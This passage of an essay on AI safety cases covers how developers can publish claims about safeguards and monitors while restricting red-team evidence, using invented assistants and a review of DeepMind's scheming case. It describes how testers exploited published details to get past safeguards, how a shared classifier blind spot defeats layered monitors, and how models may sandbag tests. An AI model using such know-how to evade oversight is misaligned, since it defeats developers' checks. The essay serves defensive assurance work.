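The developer's first draft of Monitoring stated how many flags prompt a review and how long staff take to respond. The published version reads: "When a novice gets past the safeguards, the developer closes the account before he has the answers he needs, in at least nine cases out of ten." An outsider could test this with the developer's permission. If the claim is true, the chance that three independent attempts all go uncaught is at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so three successes would be strong evidence against it. The attempts would have to use different methods, though, because a monitor that misses a method once will probably miss it again.

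It helps to write these claims before the restricted modules exist. Hawkins, Kelly and Habli did this in *Developing Assurance Cases for D-MILS Systems*, for high-assurance computer systems that run across a network and contain components from outside suppliers. Their argument specifies the exact claim that a supplier's module must support but lets the supplier choose the method. Larch's red team can likewise work towards a claim that is already published, which makes the developer less tempted to choose one that fits the results.

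### Adding a bridging module

The red team's module has twelve top claims, one for each family of bypass methods, with a time for each. These claims don't closely resemble the published sentence. Under GSN, the developer can't paraphrase them in the public layer, so something has to connect them to the public claim.

Kelly describes a similar problem in aviation. The top of a safety case may need a claim stated in the terms of a British defence standard, while the software team has evidence only in the terms of a civil aviation standard. He translates between them with a module that breaks each claim into its parts and argues from the parts of one to the parts of the other.

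Larch's developer adds a bridging module of this kind. Its top claim is the public Safeguards sentence, and it rests on four others:

- The quickest family of methods took 41 hours on average for the full set of requests.
- The answers would save a novice at most 30 hours.
- Novices are no quicker than the testers.
- No method outside the twelve families is much quicker than those inside.

The bridge is also restricted, because it cites the times. It makes maintenance easier, since the red team can repeat its tests and replace the figure of 41 without changing the public sentence, as long as the new figure stays above 30.

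It can also hide a mistake. The red team measured particular methods, but the public sentence covers any method a novice might try. That sentence therefore depends on a claim about untested methods, which testing cannot prove. If the developer left that claim inside the bridge, the public would mistake Safeguards for a measured result, so the developer publishes it as an assumption, without naming any method.

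### The restricted evidence reference

A restricted evidence reference is a public entry about evidence that the public can't see. Larch's public layer has two, one for each restricted module. In GSN, nothing may go beneath an away goal, so the developer attaches each reference to its claim as context. This is the entry for Safeguards.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | RE-1 |
| Version | 3, in the public layer for the third quarter of 2026 |
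| Kind of evidence | Report of a red-team exercise, with transcripts, times and grades, and the argument from these results to the claim. The testers were contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. They earned a bonus for each success and owned no shares in the company. |
| Claim supported | Safeguards: "A novice who wants Larch's help with an attack will, on average, spend more time getting past its safeguards than the help saves him." |
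| Load-bearing? | Yes. Without this claim the top claim does not follow. |
| Reason for restriction | The report contains working bypass methods and the set of harmful requests. The developer has withheld nothing in it for commercial reasons. |
| Assumptions | No method that the red team missed is much quicker than those it found. No working method is in public circulation. The safeguards in service are at least as strong as those in the test. The times depend partly on Monitoring. |
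| Who has read it | The company's safety board. Two outside reviewers, who read the whole report in August 2026 and judged that the restriction hides nothing that would change the claim. |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |
| What would invalidate it | A new version of the model. Weaker filters. A new kind of input or tool. A working bypass in public circulation. Evidence that a tester had a reason to hold back. |

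The core of this entry follows advice in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* on what the reviewers call controlled disclosure. A developer that has to restrict evidence should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted outside reviewers see it where possible. In the entry, the identifier, version and kind of evidence show that the evidence exists, the claim and the load-bearing field show its role, and another field records which outsiders have had access. The reviewers accept that the public can't fully review such a case, but think it much better than one that "silently depends on unavailable private material".

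Omissions of that kind happen even in careful work. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a report on the risks from several companies' systems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR acknowledged that some supporting context was missing but did not mark each omission for the public. The paper suggests that evaluators state whether redactions are material to their conclusions, as Larch's outside reviewers do in the entry.

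The fields for assumptions, expiry and invalidation come from the reviewers' wider advice on what every safety case should contain. They criticised DeepMind's case for setting its period of validity informally. The case covered immediate successors of the model within four months and gave no measurable condition that would end its validity sooner. A reader who can't see the evidence needs such conditions even more. She can't tell for herself that a report has gone out of date, but she can notice that Larch has started to accept a new kind of file and ask whether RE-1 still holds.

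The version field refers to a release of the whole public layer because, if every document in a modular case cited a particular version of every other, one change would force a revision of them all. SCSC suggests an overarching document that lists which versions belong together, and Larch's developer publishes such a list each quarter.

A developer may also want to publish a few individual test results. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in AI models that reason at length before answering, has a protocol for this. The protocol removes procedures, materials, bypass steps and anything else a reader could act on. It keeps the model's name, a prompt identifier, the type of failure and enough harmless context to understand it. This works well for a research paper, but for a product in service, even the type of failure may show attackers where to start.

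### Testing for leaks

Clymer and colleagues require the red team to know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker will. If a developer plans to describe its safeguards at launch and the red team has not seen the description, the red team will take longer to defeat them than an attacker who has read it. A public safety case is one such description, so publishing the public layer can make the red team's result out of date. The developer therefore has to give the layer to the red team and have them test the safeguards with it before anyone else reads it.

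Larch's developer recruits two fresh groups of testers with the same skills and gives both the same requests. One group also receives the draft public layer, its earlier versions and the developer's help pages, because statements that are harmless apart can be useful together. The group without the layer needs 41 hours on average, as before, and the group with it needs 34. Thirty-four hours is still more than the 30 hours the answers save, but the margin has fallen from 11 hours to 4. The groups are small, so the difference might be due to chance, but the developer interviews the quicker group anyway and finds three sources of help.

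The exact figures in the draft helped the testers most. The draft said that the developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on any bypass it has found. The testers concluded that a new bypass would work for up to a day, so they saved up their questions and asked them all at once. The final version says only that retraining is frequent. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, daily retraining is enough because experts judge that a novice can't make use of more than three answers a day. A reader who doesn't know the interval can't check that reasoning and has to rely on the outside reviewers.

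A band can preserve more of what readers need to check the argument if the developer sets its edge at the threshold the argument uses. If the developer published exactly how soon risk would pass the limit after the safeguards failed completely, attackers would learn how much they could gain by breaking them. For Larch the figure is three months, the same as in an illustrative simulation by Clymer and colleagues. The developer promises to deal with any failure within two months. If it published a band of one to six months, readers could not tell whether two months was soon enough. With "more than two months", they could tell, and the developer would reveal less about how long an attack takes than if it published the exact figure.

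The draft's list of limitations also revealed a gap. It said that the red team had tested requests in English, Spanish and Chinese, and the testers immediately tried other languages. The reviewers of DeepMind's case want developers to identify the weakest parts of their argument, but this sentence helps an attacker as much as an honest reader. The developer could write instead that the tests did not cover every language. A reader would then know that a gap exists, but not whether it concerns a language with a few thousand speakers or one with hundreds of millions. Closing the gap before publication would be better. When that isn't possible, the developer can give the outside reviewers the details, publish the vague version with a date for the repair, and assume in its own risk estimate that attacks through the gap succeed.

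The layout of the modules also helped the testers. The draft showed three smaller modules inside Safeguards: TextFilter, ImageFilter and AccountChecks. Larch also accepts uploaded files, and the testers guessed that nobody had written a module about them. In the final version, Safeguards is a single module with no visible parts. To make up for this, the developer lists every kind of input in the public context, so that the Safeguards claim plainly covers files as well as text and images.

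The developer left one detail of the layout in RE-1, that the red team's times depend partly on Monitoring. This might encourage an attacker to look for a cheap way to replace a banned account. But without it, readers would treat Safeguards and Monitoring as independent defences, when a failure of the monitor would weaken both.

Changes between versions can also leak information. If "nine cases out of ten" became "eight" one day, attackers would know that some attack had just started to work. Publishing only once a quarter hides the timing, but the public may then rely for weeks on a claim that the developer knows to be false. That delay is defensible only if the developer restricts access to Larch in the meantime.

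After these changes, a new group that has read the layer needs 40 hours. The developer uses 40 instead of 41 in the bridging module because real attackers will have read the layer too. Attackers will also far outnumber the testers and can share what they find, so the red team keeps working after release.

### The finished public layer

Before publishing, the developer gives the outline to an engineer who hasn't seen the restricted modules and asks whether the top claim follows. She finds a gap in Response. In the draft, the developer promised a repair within one month of learning of a failure, but didn't specify how long it might take to learn of one. If that took ten weeks, the repair could come after the three months were up. The developer rewords the promise so that the deadline runs from the failure itself.

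- Top claim: Offering Larch to the public does not give novice attackers serious help in shutting down a water or power supply.
  - Context: Help is "serious" if it raises the expected yearly harm from such attacks by more than the limit in the developer's published policy.
  - Context: Larch version 2 runs on the developer's own servers and accepts text, images and files.
  - Assumption: Nobody outside the company has a copy of the model.
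  - Strategy: Argue that Larch could give serious help only to novices who use the public service, that the average novice gains nothing, that the developer stops most of the exceptions, and that it corrects any failure in time.
    - Coverage: Larch could give serious help only by answering requests from novices through the public service.
      - Evidence: list of the ways in which someone could carry out such an attack
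      - Evidence: results of hacking tests, by broad stage of an attack
      - Evidence: signed comments from three outside experts
    - Safeguards (restricted module): A novice who wants Larch's help with an attack will, on average, spend more time getting past its safeguards than the help saves him.
      - Restricted evidence reference RE-1: report of a red-team exercise
    - Monitoring (restricted module): When a novice gets past the safeguards, the developer closes the account before he has the answers he needs, in at least nine cases out of ten.
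      - Restricted evidence reference RE-2: tests of the monitor and records of staff reviews
    - Response: Within two months of any failure in the safeguards or the monitor, and before the added harm passes the limit, the developer corrects the failure or restricts access to Larch.
      - The developer discovers a failure within one month. Evidence: record of how quickly it discovered past failures, to the nearest week
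      - It corrects the failure or restricts access within one further month. Evidence: published policy and reports of two practice drills
      - If the safeguards failed completely, the added harm would stay below the limit for more than two months. Evidence: an uplift model with rounded inputs, which readers can run for themselves

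## The view that a well-specified interface is enough

An outside reader could build on a restricted module's claims without knowing how the author supports them, just as an engineer can design a radio without knowing how its components are made. The engineer relies on each component's data sheet, which lists the conditions the component needs and the performance it gives under them.

### Promises in place of explanations

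Kelly's module interface uses the "rely-guarantee" method of Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who worked on programs whose parts can interfere with one another. Other programmers can use a piece of code without reading it, as long as the stated conditions hold.

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, apply this pattern to assurance cases. They work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment. Their "contract" is narrower than Kelly's record of how modules fit together. It is a pair (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about everything outside a component and G is what the component guarantees if they hold. Engineers argue for each component in its own module, and for each link between components in a further module. If the first component has the contract (A₁, G₁) and the second has (A₂,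 G₂), the link module must show that G₁ implies A₂. Then

A₁ → G₁, G₁ → A₂ and A₂ → G₂, so A₁ → G₂.

No step in this chain refers to the internals of either component. McGeorge and Glomsrud want engineers to be able to assure each part without knowing anything about the others. They add an assumption to the argument for the whole system so that this argument doesn't have to name the component that meets the assumption. If someone replaces that component, only the link module needs rework. A developer could use the same method to keep a sensitive component out of its public layer.

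DNV's engineers took up modular contracts partly because of confidentiality between companies. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes their work on a ferry that navigates by itself. They first tried to write one argument for the whole ferry, but it needed too many claims with too many links between them, and the parties who shared responsibility did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other. With contracts, the team responsible for sensing guarantees data about every obstacle, and the team planning the ferry's movements can rely on that data without knowing how the sensors work. The system that manoeuvres the ferry is very complex, but McGeorge and Glomsrud left out its inner details because it was already assured and had a proven record.

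Manufacturers could use suppliers' cases in much the same way. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a component that detects whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier guarantees correct information under stated assumptions, and the manufacturer checks that other suppliers' guarantees meet those assumptions. The user has to meet some of the assumptions instead. If the component uses an infrared camera, it can detect workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear.

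Larch's public claims follow Kelly's advice to state the property achieved and leave out the method. The developer can rebuild its monitor every week, and the public claim stays true as long as the new version still catches nine in ten of the novices who get past the safeguards. Few readers could judge whether the monitor works by reading its design, but many could understand a precise claim about its performance, and some could test that claim from outside. On this view, a claim that outsiders could refute if it were false is more useful to them than the developer's documents.

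### What each party sees in a smartcard evaluation

Smartcard makers have had to solve this problem in practice. A bank card contains a chip from one company and an application from another, and the chip company does not want to explain its defences to everyone who writes software for it. Both companies can submit their work for evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products. In a "composite evaluation", one laboratory evaluates the chip, and another later reuses the results when it evaluates the chip and application together. *Composite product evaluation smart cards and similar devices*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says one aim is to evaluate a platform once for several applications and customers. The current EU documents date from December 2025.

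The public gets a certification report and a security target, which sets out the security claims for the product. CCDB's *ST sanitising for publication* (2006) lets the security target appear in a "lite" version with proprietary technical information removed or paraphrased, though this version must keep a minimum content. The EU's Common Criteria scheme, set up by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), also has an annex section on sanitising security targets for publication.

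Under the rules in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), each company receives the documents it needs. The table lists the main documents. The sponsor commissions the evaluation, and the integrator puts the application on the chip.

| Document | Sponsor | Integrator | Application developer | Second laboratory | Certification body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
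| Certification report on the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User guidance for the chip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security target for the chip | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted report from the chip's evaluation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the application's design suits the chip | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The application developer works from the chip's interface, but the laboratory that judges the combined product also receives the restricted report. This is an extract from the chip laboratory's full technical report, which contains proprietary information that nobody may publish. SOGIS-MRA's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024), a template for the extract issued by a group of European certification authorities, explains why the second laboratory needs it. A chip may contain sensors, shielding and other protections that the user guidance omits because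 the user cannot adjust them or switch them off. The second laboratory has to know about them to interpret its attacks on the finished card. If an attack fails, for example, the laboratory needs to know whether the application or a sensor in the chip stopped it.

Under SOGIS-MRA, the extract should also describe how well the chip's main parts are separated, any technical dependencies between the chip and what the next company adds, the configuration options that might affect the evaluation, and any interface that a developer cannot use without losing certification. So an industry with decades of practice in sealed components gives the interface to people who build on them, and gives more than the interface to people who certify the result. An outside reader of a safety case has a task closer to the second laboratory's, but has roughly the documents that a customer gets.

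The scheme also limits how long anyone may rely on the restricted report. The second laboratory must submit its own results within 18 months of the report's date. When several products build on one another, the limit runs from the oldest report in the chain. The certification body can demand a new assessment sooner if attack methods have changed significantly. If the second laboratory finds a weakness in the chip, it must tell the body that certified the chip. The certification report on the combined product names the restricted report it relies on, so customers know that report exists even though they cannot read it.

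### The grey-box objection

Kelly supplied much of the reasoning for sealed modules, but his own interface is a "grey box" with all the context and evidence on show. A contract covers only the conditions that somebody has written down. Suppose the author of a module claims that A implies G, when the evidence really supports only

(A ∧ H) → G,

where H is a condition nobody thought to mention. In the system for which the author wrote the module, H may always be true, so the omission causes no trouble and no test reveals it. The trouble starts when someone uses the module elsewhere.

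This is why Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket. Its designers reused guidance software from Ariane 4, part of which could handle only the horizontal speeds that the older rocket reached early in its flight. Ariane 5 went faster, so the software failed, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. The software had worked on Ariane 4, and a promise that it would "provide correct guidance data" would have looked just as good for the new rocket.

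Kelly also describes a mismatch that involves no reuse. The evidence in one module may rely on the simplifying assumption that two parts of the system are independent, while a system model in another module shows that one depends on the other. Each module can look sound by itself. Comparing only their top claims would not reveal the conflict, though comparing their full lists of context and evidence might. One of Kelly's examples argues for a system's safety function by function, and it makes "all functions are independent" a separate claim with its own supporting module.

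McGeorge and Glomsrud accept much of this. In their 2024 paper they acknowledge that contracts give no insight into how a system behaves, and they leave it to specialists to check that the contracts are complete. In the ferry paper they add that nobody can be sure a list of assumptions is complete without strong knowledge of the technology behind it. They assess the risk of a contract by asking whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption were true. For a link, they ask whether one component's guarantee could hold while the assumption that depends on it was false. A reader of the public layer can attempt the second question, because it concerns the wording of two claims, but she can't answer the first from the interface alone, because the answer depends on what is inside the component. They also want a model of what each part of the system does and controls, because failures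 that arise from interactions would be very hard to find without one.

The grey box poses a further problem for an author who wants to keep a method secret, because an honest list of assumptions can reveal it. The supplier of the worker detector could leave the word "infrared" out of its guarantee, but a warning about heavily insulated clothing would let any engineer guess how the detector works. Larch's testers exploited a stated limitation in much the same way. Adler and Klaes do not face this conflict, because their suppliers share much more than a list of promises. Their format links each supplier's case to its hazard assessment, architecture and models of how errors spread.

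### Two true claims and a false conclusion

Rowan is another invented AI assistant. Its developer restricts the modules on safeguards and monitoring, and publishes one claim from each. The safeguards fail to stop 5% of attempts to get dangerous help, and the monitor misses 10% of attempts. The developer's policy allows both defences to fail together in at most 1% of attempts. Multiplying the two figures gives

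0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

or 0.5%, comfortably inside the limit.

But multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the defences fail independently. In general, the chance that both fail is the safeguards' failure rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses an attempt *that has already got past the safeguards*. That chance could be as high as 100%, in which case both defences would fail in 5% of attempts, ten times the developer's figure.

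The restricted modules show that the safeguards and the monitor use the same classifier, a program that scores each request for signs of danger. The safeguards block requests with high scores, and the monitor counts the high scores on each account. A dangerous request disguised so that the classifier gives it a low score will therefore get past both. Both teams measured their figures correctly, 5% for the safeguards and 10% for the monitor, and neither has any reason to mention which classifier the other uses.

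Suppose that a share c of attempts falls into the classifier's blind spot, where both defences always fail, and that outside it they fail independently. If the overall figures are still 5% and 10%, the chance that both fail is

c + (0.05 − c)(0.10 − c) / (1 − c).

| Attempts in the blind spot | Both defences fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

A blind spot that covers one attempt in a hundred is enough to break the developer's policy, with both published claims still true.

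An alert outsider could have spotted part of the problem without opening either module. The two claims don't imply the conclusion, because the argument is missing the premise that the safeguards and the monitor fail independently. From the published figures, she could work out that the true value lies between 0% and 5%, but not where in that range. If the developer then added the missing premise, the argument would be valid, but she would have no way to find out that the premise was false.

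Defenders of the interface can reply that the developer specified it badly. Larch's monitoring claim is better because it covers only novices who have already got past the safeguards. With a claim in that form, 5% and 10% do multiply to 0.5%, whether or not the defences share a classifier. This is a good reply, and anyone who publishes claims about layered defences should word them this way.

It changes what the monitoring team has to do, however. The team can no longer test the monitor on a general sample of attempts. It needs the attempts that got past the safeguards, which are in the other restricted module. With a blind spot of 2%, the monitor would miss about 45% of these, and the team would discover that it couldn't honestly publish the claim. The figure can also go out of date even if the monitor hasn't changed, because new safeguards let through different attempts. The better interface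 therefore depends on information passing between the hidden modules, and an outsider can't see whether that happened.

### Publishing the shared dependencies

Rowan's developer could publish a sanitised list of what its restricted modules share. One entry might read, "Safeguards and Monitoring use the same classifier." A reader would then know not to multiply the two figures and would use 5% until the developer gave a reason to use a lower one. The entry need not describe the classifier or the requests it misses.

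Even so, attackers can learn from the entry that a disguise that works against the safeguards will probably work against the monitor too, so they can keep using it and worry less about losing their accounts. Replacing "classifier" with "component" hides very little. The developer can avoid the leak by always assuming the worst case for restricted modules, whether or not they share anything. It would then publish 5% every time, and attackers would learn nothing from the choice. But 5% is above Rowan's limit, so the developer would have to improve the safeguards until they stopped 99% of attempts on their own, or give up the claim. Always assuming the worst case would also deny developers credit for defences that are in fact independent.

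A list also contains only the dependencies that somebody has found. If Rowan had two classifiers from different suppliers, a list of parts would show nothing in common, yet both suppliers might have trained on the same harmful requests and left the same gap. The dependency might instead be in the evidence. Kelly points out that safety analyses in different modules may describe the same component failure differently, and that checking whether they agree is itself a research problem. If both of Rowan's teams tested with the same 500 requests, a mistake in choosing those requests would make both results too favourable. Whoever compiles the list would need to read both modules closely enough to notice this, so a sanitised list is worth publishing, but its value depends on that reading.

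### One reader for all the restricted modules

The developer could instead have one person read every restricted module and check that they are consistent. She would look for shared components, shared data, and assumptions in one module that another contradicts. If a different reader checked each pair of modules (45 pairs for ten restricted modules), nobody would see the whole case.

The second laboratory in a smartcard evaluation does a similar job for two components. Under the rules in the Joint Interpretation Library, its work includes checking that the application's design meets the chip's requirements, testing the combined product's functions and analysing it for weaknesses. It works from an extract instead of the full report on the chip, so a consistency reader might not need every working attack. An extract for Rowan could list the components, data, assumptions and test conditions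 in each module and leave out the transcripts. What goes into the extract would matter a great deal. In the smartcard scheme, a laboratory prepares it, and the chip's developer does not choose what the next laboratory learns.

Rowan's developer should test both defences together. In 200 attempts, it should see about one double failure if the true rate is 0.5% and about ten if it is 5%, a difference that would be hard to miss. But the test cannot replace all this reading, because it will not reveal a disguise that no tester thinks to try. Testers who know about the shared classifier can look for its blind spot. SOGIS-MRA expects laboratories to need knowledge of hidden mechanisms even when they can attack the finished card as much as they like.

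If such a reader is available, competent and free to report what she finds, the public can rely on the interface for a claim about Rowan as a whole. This position is more modest than the one with the data sheet, because members of the public can use a claim based on the interface only if somebody else has inspected what is behind it.

### Separate cases that exchange information

A consistency check at the end may come too late to change the design. The safety and security teams on a large project face a similar problem, since each keeps its own case and can undermine the other's. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, observe that safety engineers value openness, while security engineers treat hiding information as a legitimate defence. They warn that a transparent safety argument gives attackers "a clear blueprint of system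 weaknesses". They propose that the teams work separately and exchange information at agreed points, and their framework outline includes steps to restrict what the teams share.

Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, develops this into a process with five steps:

1. The two teams agree on goals, vocabulary and the points at which they will exchange information.
2. Each team plans its own work and records what it needs from the other.
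3. Each team writes its own argument and connects it to its evidence.
4. The teams meet and link items in one case to items in the other.
5. They update the links whenever something changes.

Johnson's example is an insulin pump. The safety team claims that it has dealt adequately with the risk of an overdose. It supports this claim with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could cause an overdose, one of which is a malicious command. The security team has its own diagram of how an attacker might issue such a command. At the exchange, experts link the two entries. In 2016, researchers disclosed that a real pump sent its messages unencrypted and that an attacker could imitate its remote control. With the link in place, when a discovery like this enters the security case, the safety team immediately learns that its claim may be false, without having to know how the attack works.

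That feature suits restricted modules well. Rowan's teams could agree at the start on what counts as an attempt and when to exchange information. Before testing, each team would give a list of its components and data to the other team or to a single coordinator, and this would reveal the shared classifier. The teams would then link "the classifier misses a disguised request" in one module to the same event in the other. After testing, the safeguards team would hand over the successful attempts, and the monitoring team would replay them. When somebody later discovered a new disguise, the link would mark both public claims for review, even if most of the monitoring team never saw the disguise.

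The framework relies on experts' judgement to find the links, as it did for the pump, so two teams could hold every scheduled meeting and still miss a common source of training data. Johnson reports only a partial evaluation, in which case studies found the approach somewhat useful, and leaves open how many exchanges a project needs and what the teams should share at each one. An industry standard requires at least three exchanges for the insulin pump, and Johnson thinks more are necessary. The right number for an AI model probably depends on how often its defences change. If Rowan's developer retrained the classifier every week and the two teams met once a quarter, the published figure could be wrong for nearly three months before anyone with access to both modules had a reason to check it.

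## The view that an unseen module leaves its claim unsupported

An engineer who relies on a data sheet can test the component, return it or sue the supplier. The outside reader of a safety case usually has only the developer's promise, so a sceptic would refuse to rely on a restricted module. In the fragment about model M, she would treat G3 (the claim that known tricks yield no usable help) as an unsupported assumption, like A1 (that nobody outside the company has a copy of the model). She need not think G3 is false, but she would conclude only that G1 holds if G3 does.

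### Why a hidden argument may count for nothing

An away goal, an undeveloped goal and an assumption each give an outside reader only a sentence with some context. A diagram can follow the notation correctly even when the evidence is missing or misdescribed. For G3, the red team might have tried 40 tricks when supporting the claim takes 400, or it might never have finished its report. The public diagram would look the same in either case, and software that checks the notation would pass it.

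Readers can catch such faults when the argument is public. Feakins and colleagues examined an argument that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had published as a template for showing that an AI system is incapable of serious cyberattacks. Directly beneath the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" they found evidence, but no argument for why it supports such a broad claim. If the researchers had restricted everything below that claim, Feakins and colleagues would have seen only an away goal, with no sign of the gap.

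Under Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence in an assurance case should be "indefeasible", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. People have to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and either answer each one or accept it as a residual doubt. Confidence then depends on how many potential defeaters they have dealt with and how serious these were. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence by looking at the positive argument, the results of the search for objections, and the doubts left at the end, and they reject any single measure.

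A reader can think of objections to G3 (the testers were inexperienced, or they gave up too early), but she can't answer them without opening the module. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a working trick posted on a public forum. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence fails to support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. An outsider may find a rebutting defeater in public, but she usually needs to see the evidence to find an undercutting one. She could therefore learn that G3 is false, but not that the red team's report supports it well.

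Accepted doubts are just as hard to check. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that tolerates two faults, which should be enough for any expected mission. More than two might still occur, so someone has to weigh the likelihood and harm of that and record the decision in the case. A reader who can't see the module can't tell whether someone consciously accepted a doubt or overlooked it.

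*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adapts this method to AI and describes four kinds of residual doubt. An outsider can investigate doubts about whether the public reasoning is logically coherent, and doubts about conditions in the outside world, nearly as well as the developer can. She can make some progress on doubts about steps that are logically valid but wrong for the setting, and almost none on doubts about the quality and sufficiency of withheld evidence.

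*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for the machine-learning conference based on similar reasoning. If authors can't let anyone review the evidence for a safety claim, even in confidence, they may keep the claim as background but may not use it to support a conclusion such as "below threshold" or "mitigations adequate". The paper calls this "right-scaling" the claim. The proposed rule is less strict than the sceptic's view about evidence that a confidential panel has reviewed, which authors could still use with qualifications.

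Two replies weaken the sceptic's position without defeating it. First, Assurance 2.0 requires a thorough search for defeaters and a record of it in the case, but it doesn't require every reader to do the search. Second, a developer could publish part of that record, showing which objections its reviewers raised and which they answered. However, the unanswered objections would interest attackers, as the gap in Larch's language tests did.

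The other reply is that a restricted claim has somebody's word behind it. If the developer says that it has a report supporting G3, a leak, a court or a former employee could expose the lie. The statement therefore carries some weight, and a test that the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case used on evidence shows how much. Evidence E supports a claim C only if E is more likely when C is true than when C is false:

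P(E | C) > P(E | ¬C).

Here E is the developer's announcement that a supportive report exists. A developer that believes a weak report will announce it in the same words as a developer with a strong report, so the two probabilities may be close.

### Six outsiders and a published safety case

How much the sceptic loses by ignoring hidden arguments depends on how much people can establish from public material. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives unusually direct evidence on this. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the case that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents. They used Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield was one of the six, so the team had some interest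 in showing that the method works. They also set out to prove the system unsafe, to offset a developer's bias in favour of its own case.

"Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Let H stand for "the model causes severe harm". Let S mean that it matches the best humans at stealth, and A that it has basic situational awareness, roughly a working knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind argues that

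H → (S ∧ A) and (¬S ∨ ¬A), so ¬H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supports the first premise with published research and its own thinking about threats, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The reviewers found several faults from the wording alone. DeepMind does not define "severe harm", and in a separate paper it left society to set the threshold. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. In the diagram, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text it argues only about harm through scheming, and in the abstract it uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all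 of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind supports this premise by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither accident required concealment, and the reviewers needed no inside access to find them.

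Of these two counter-examples, Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold, but the estimate they cite for CrowdStrike, $2 billion or more in Britain alone, exceeds it. DeepMind could also reply that it meant sabotage and that both events were mistakes. Narrowing the premise in this way would save it, but the top claim would then have to be narrower too.

The reviewers went through the argument step by step and listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged in its own paper. One was that a model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging), so that its score would show only the least it can do. DeepMind gave no argument to rule this out.

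Some of the most damaging findings depended on evidence that DeepMind had chosen to release. Because the tests were public, the reviewers could see that nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests check much the same thing: whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. They therefore counted only about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks the specific behaviours in the tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use. If DeepMind had restricted the tests and published only the sentence "the model did poorly on eleven tests of situational awareness", no outsider could have discovered how much the tests overlapped.

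Elsewhere, missing material stopped the reviewers or forced them to invent a substitute.

| Missing material | What it would have settled | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the system | Whether the claim covers the bare model or also its tools, memory and safeguards | Built their own, with eleven components |
| Hazard analysis and risk targets | Whether DeepMind had considered every hazard, and how much evidence was enough | Worked out four classes of route to severe harm |
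| Analysis of how critical the system is | How rigorous the case had to be | Made their own estimate, which came out high |
| Details of human oversight | Whether staff would catch a misbehaving model | Treated the claim as unsupported |
| Assessment of the remaining risk | Whether the unanswered doubts were acceptable | Left their confidence in the top claim unassessed |

The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had withheld these documents or never written them, which is the sceptic's complaint in practice. With a public entry like Larch's RE-1, they would at least have known which it was. The gaps also slowed the review. The reviewers write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

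DeepMind's case was also easier to review than most because, according to the reviewers, it is unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own weaknesses. Outsiders would probably find less in a typical case if they had less time and no inventor of the method on their team, so this review shows roughly the most that outsiders can find from public material. Nobody has compared it with a review that had full access, so the share of faults the team missed is unknown.

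More encouragingly, the doubts that the six pooled from their first, separate readings already included many of the points that the structured review later developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety work had spotted more. A few experienced readers can therefore learn a good deal about a public layer before anyone spends months on analysis.

### Five tests that need no access

The faults that the reviewers found without privileged documents suggest five tests for any case with restricted modules.

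1. *Could outsiders find out if a restricted claim were false?* Larch's Safeguards claim does well here. Plenty of people try to break popular models and post what works, so a year without a public bypass would give the claim some support from outside the hidden module. Monitoring does less well, since an outsider needs the developer's permission to test it. A claim about undefined "severe harm" fails.
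2. *Does the top claim follow if every cited claim is true?* The reader grants everything, including the restricted claims, and looks for a way in which the top claim could still be false.
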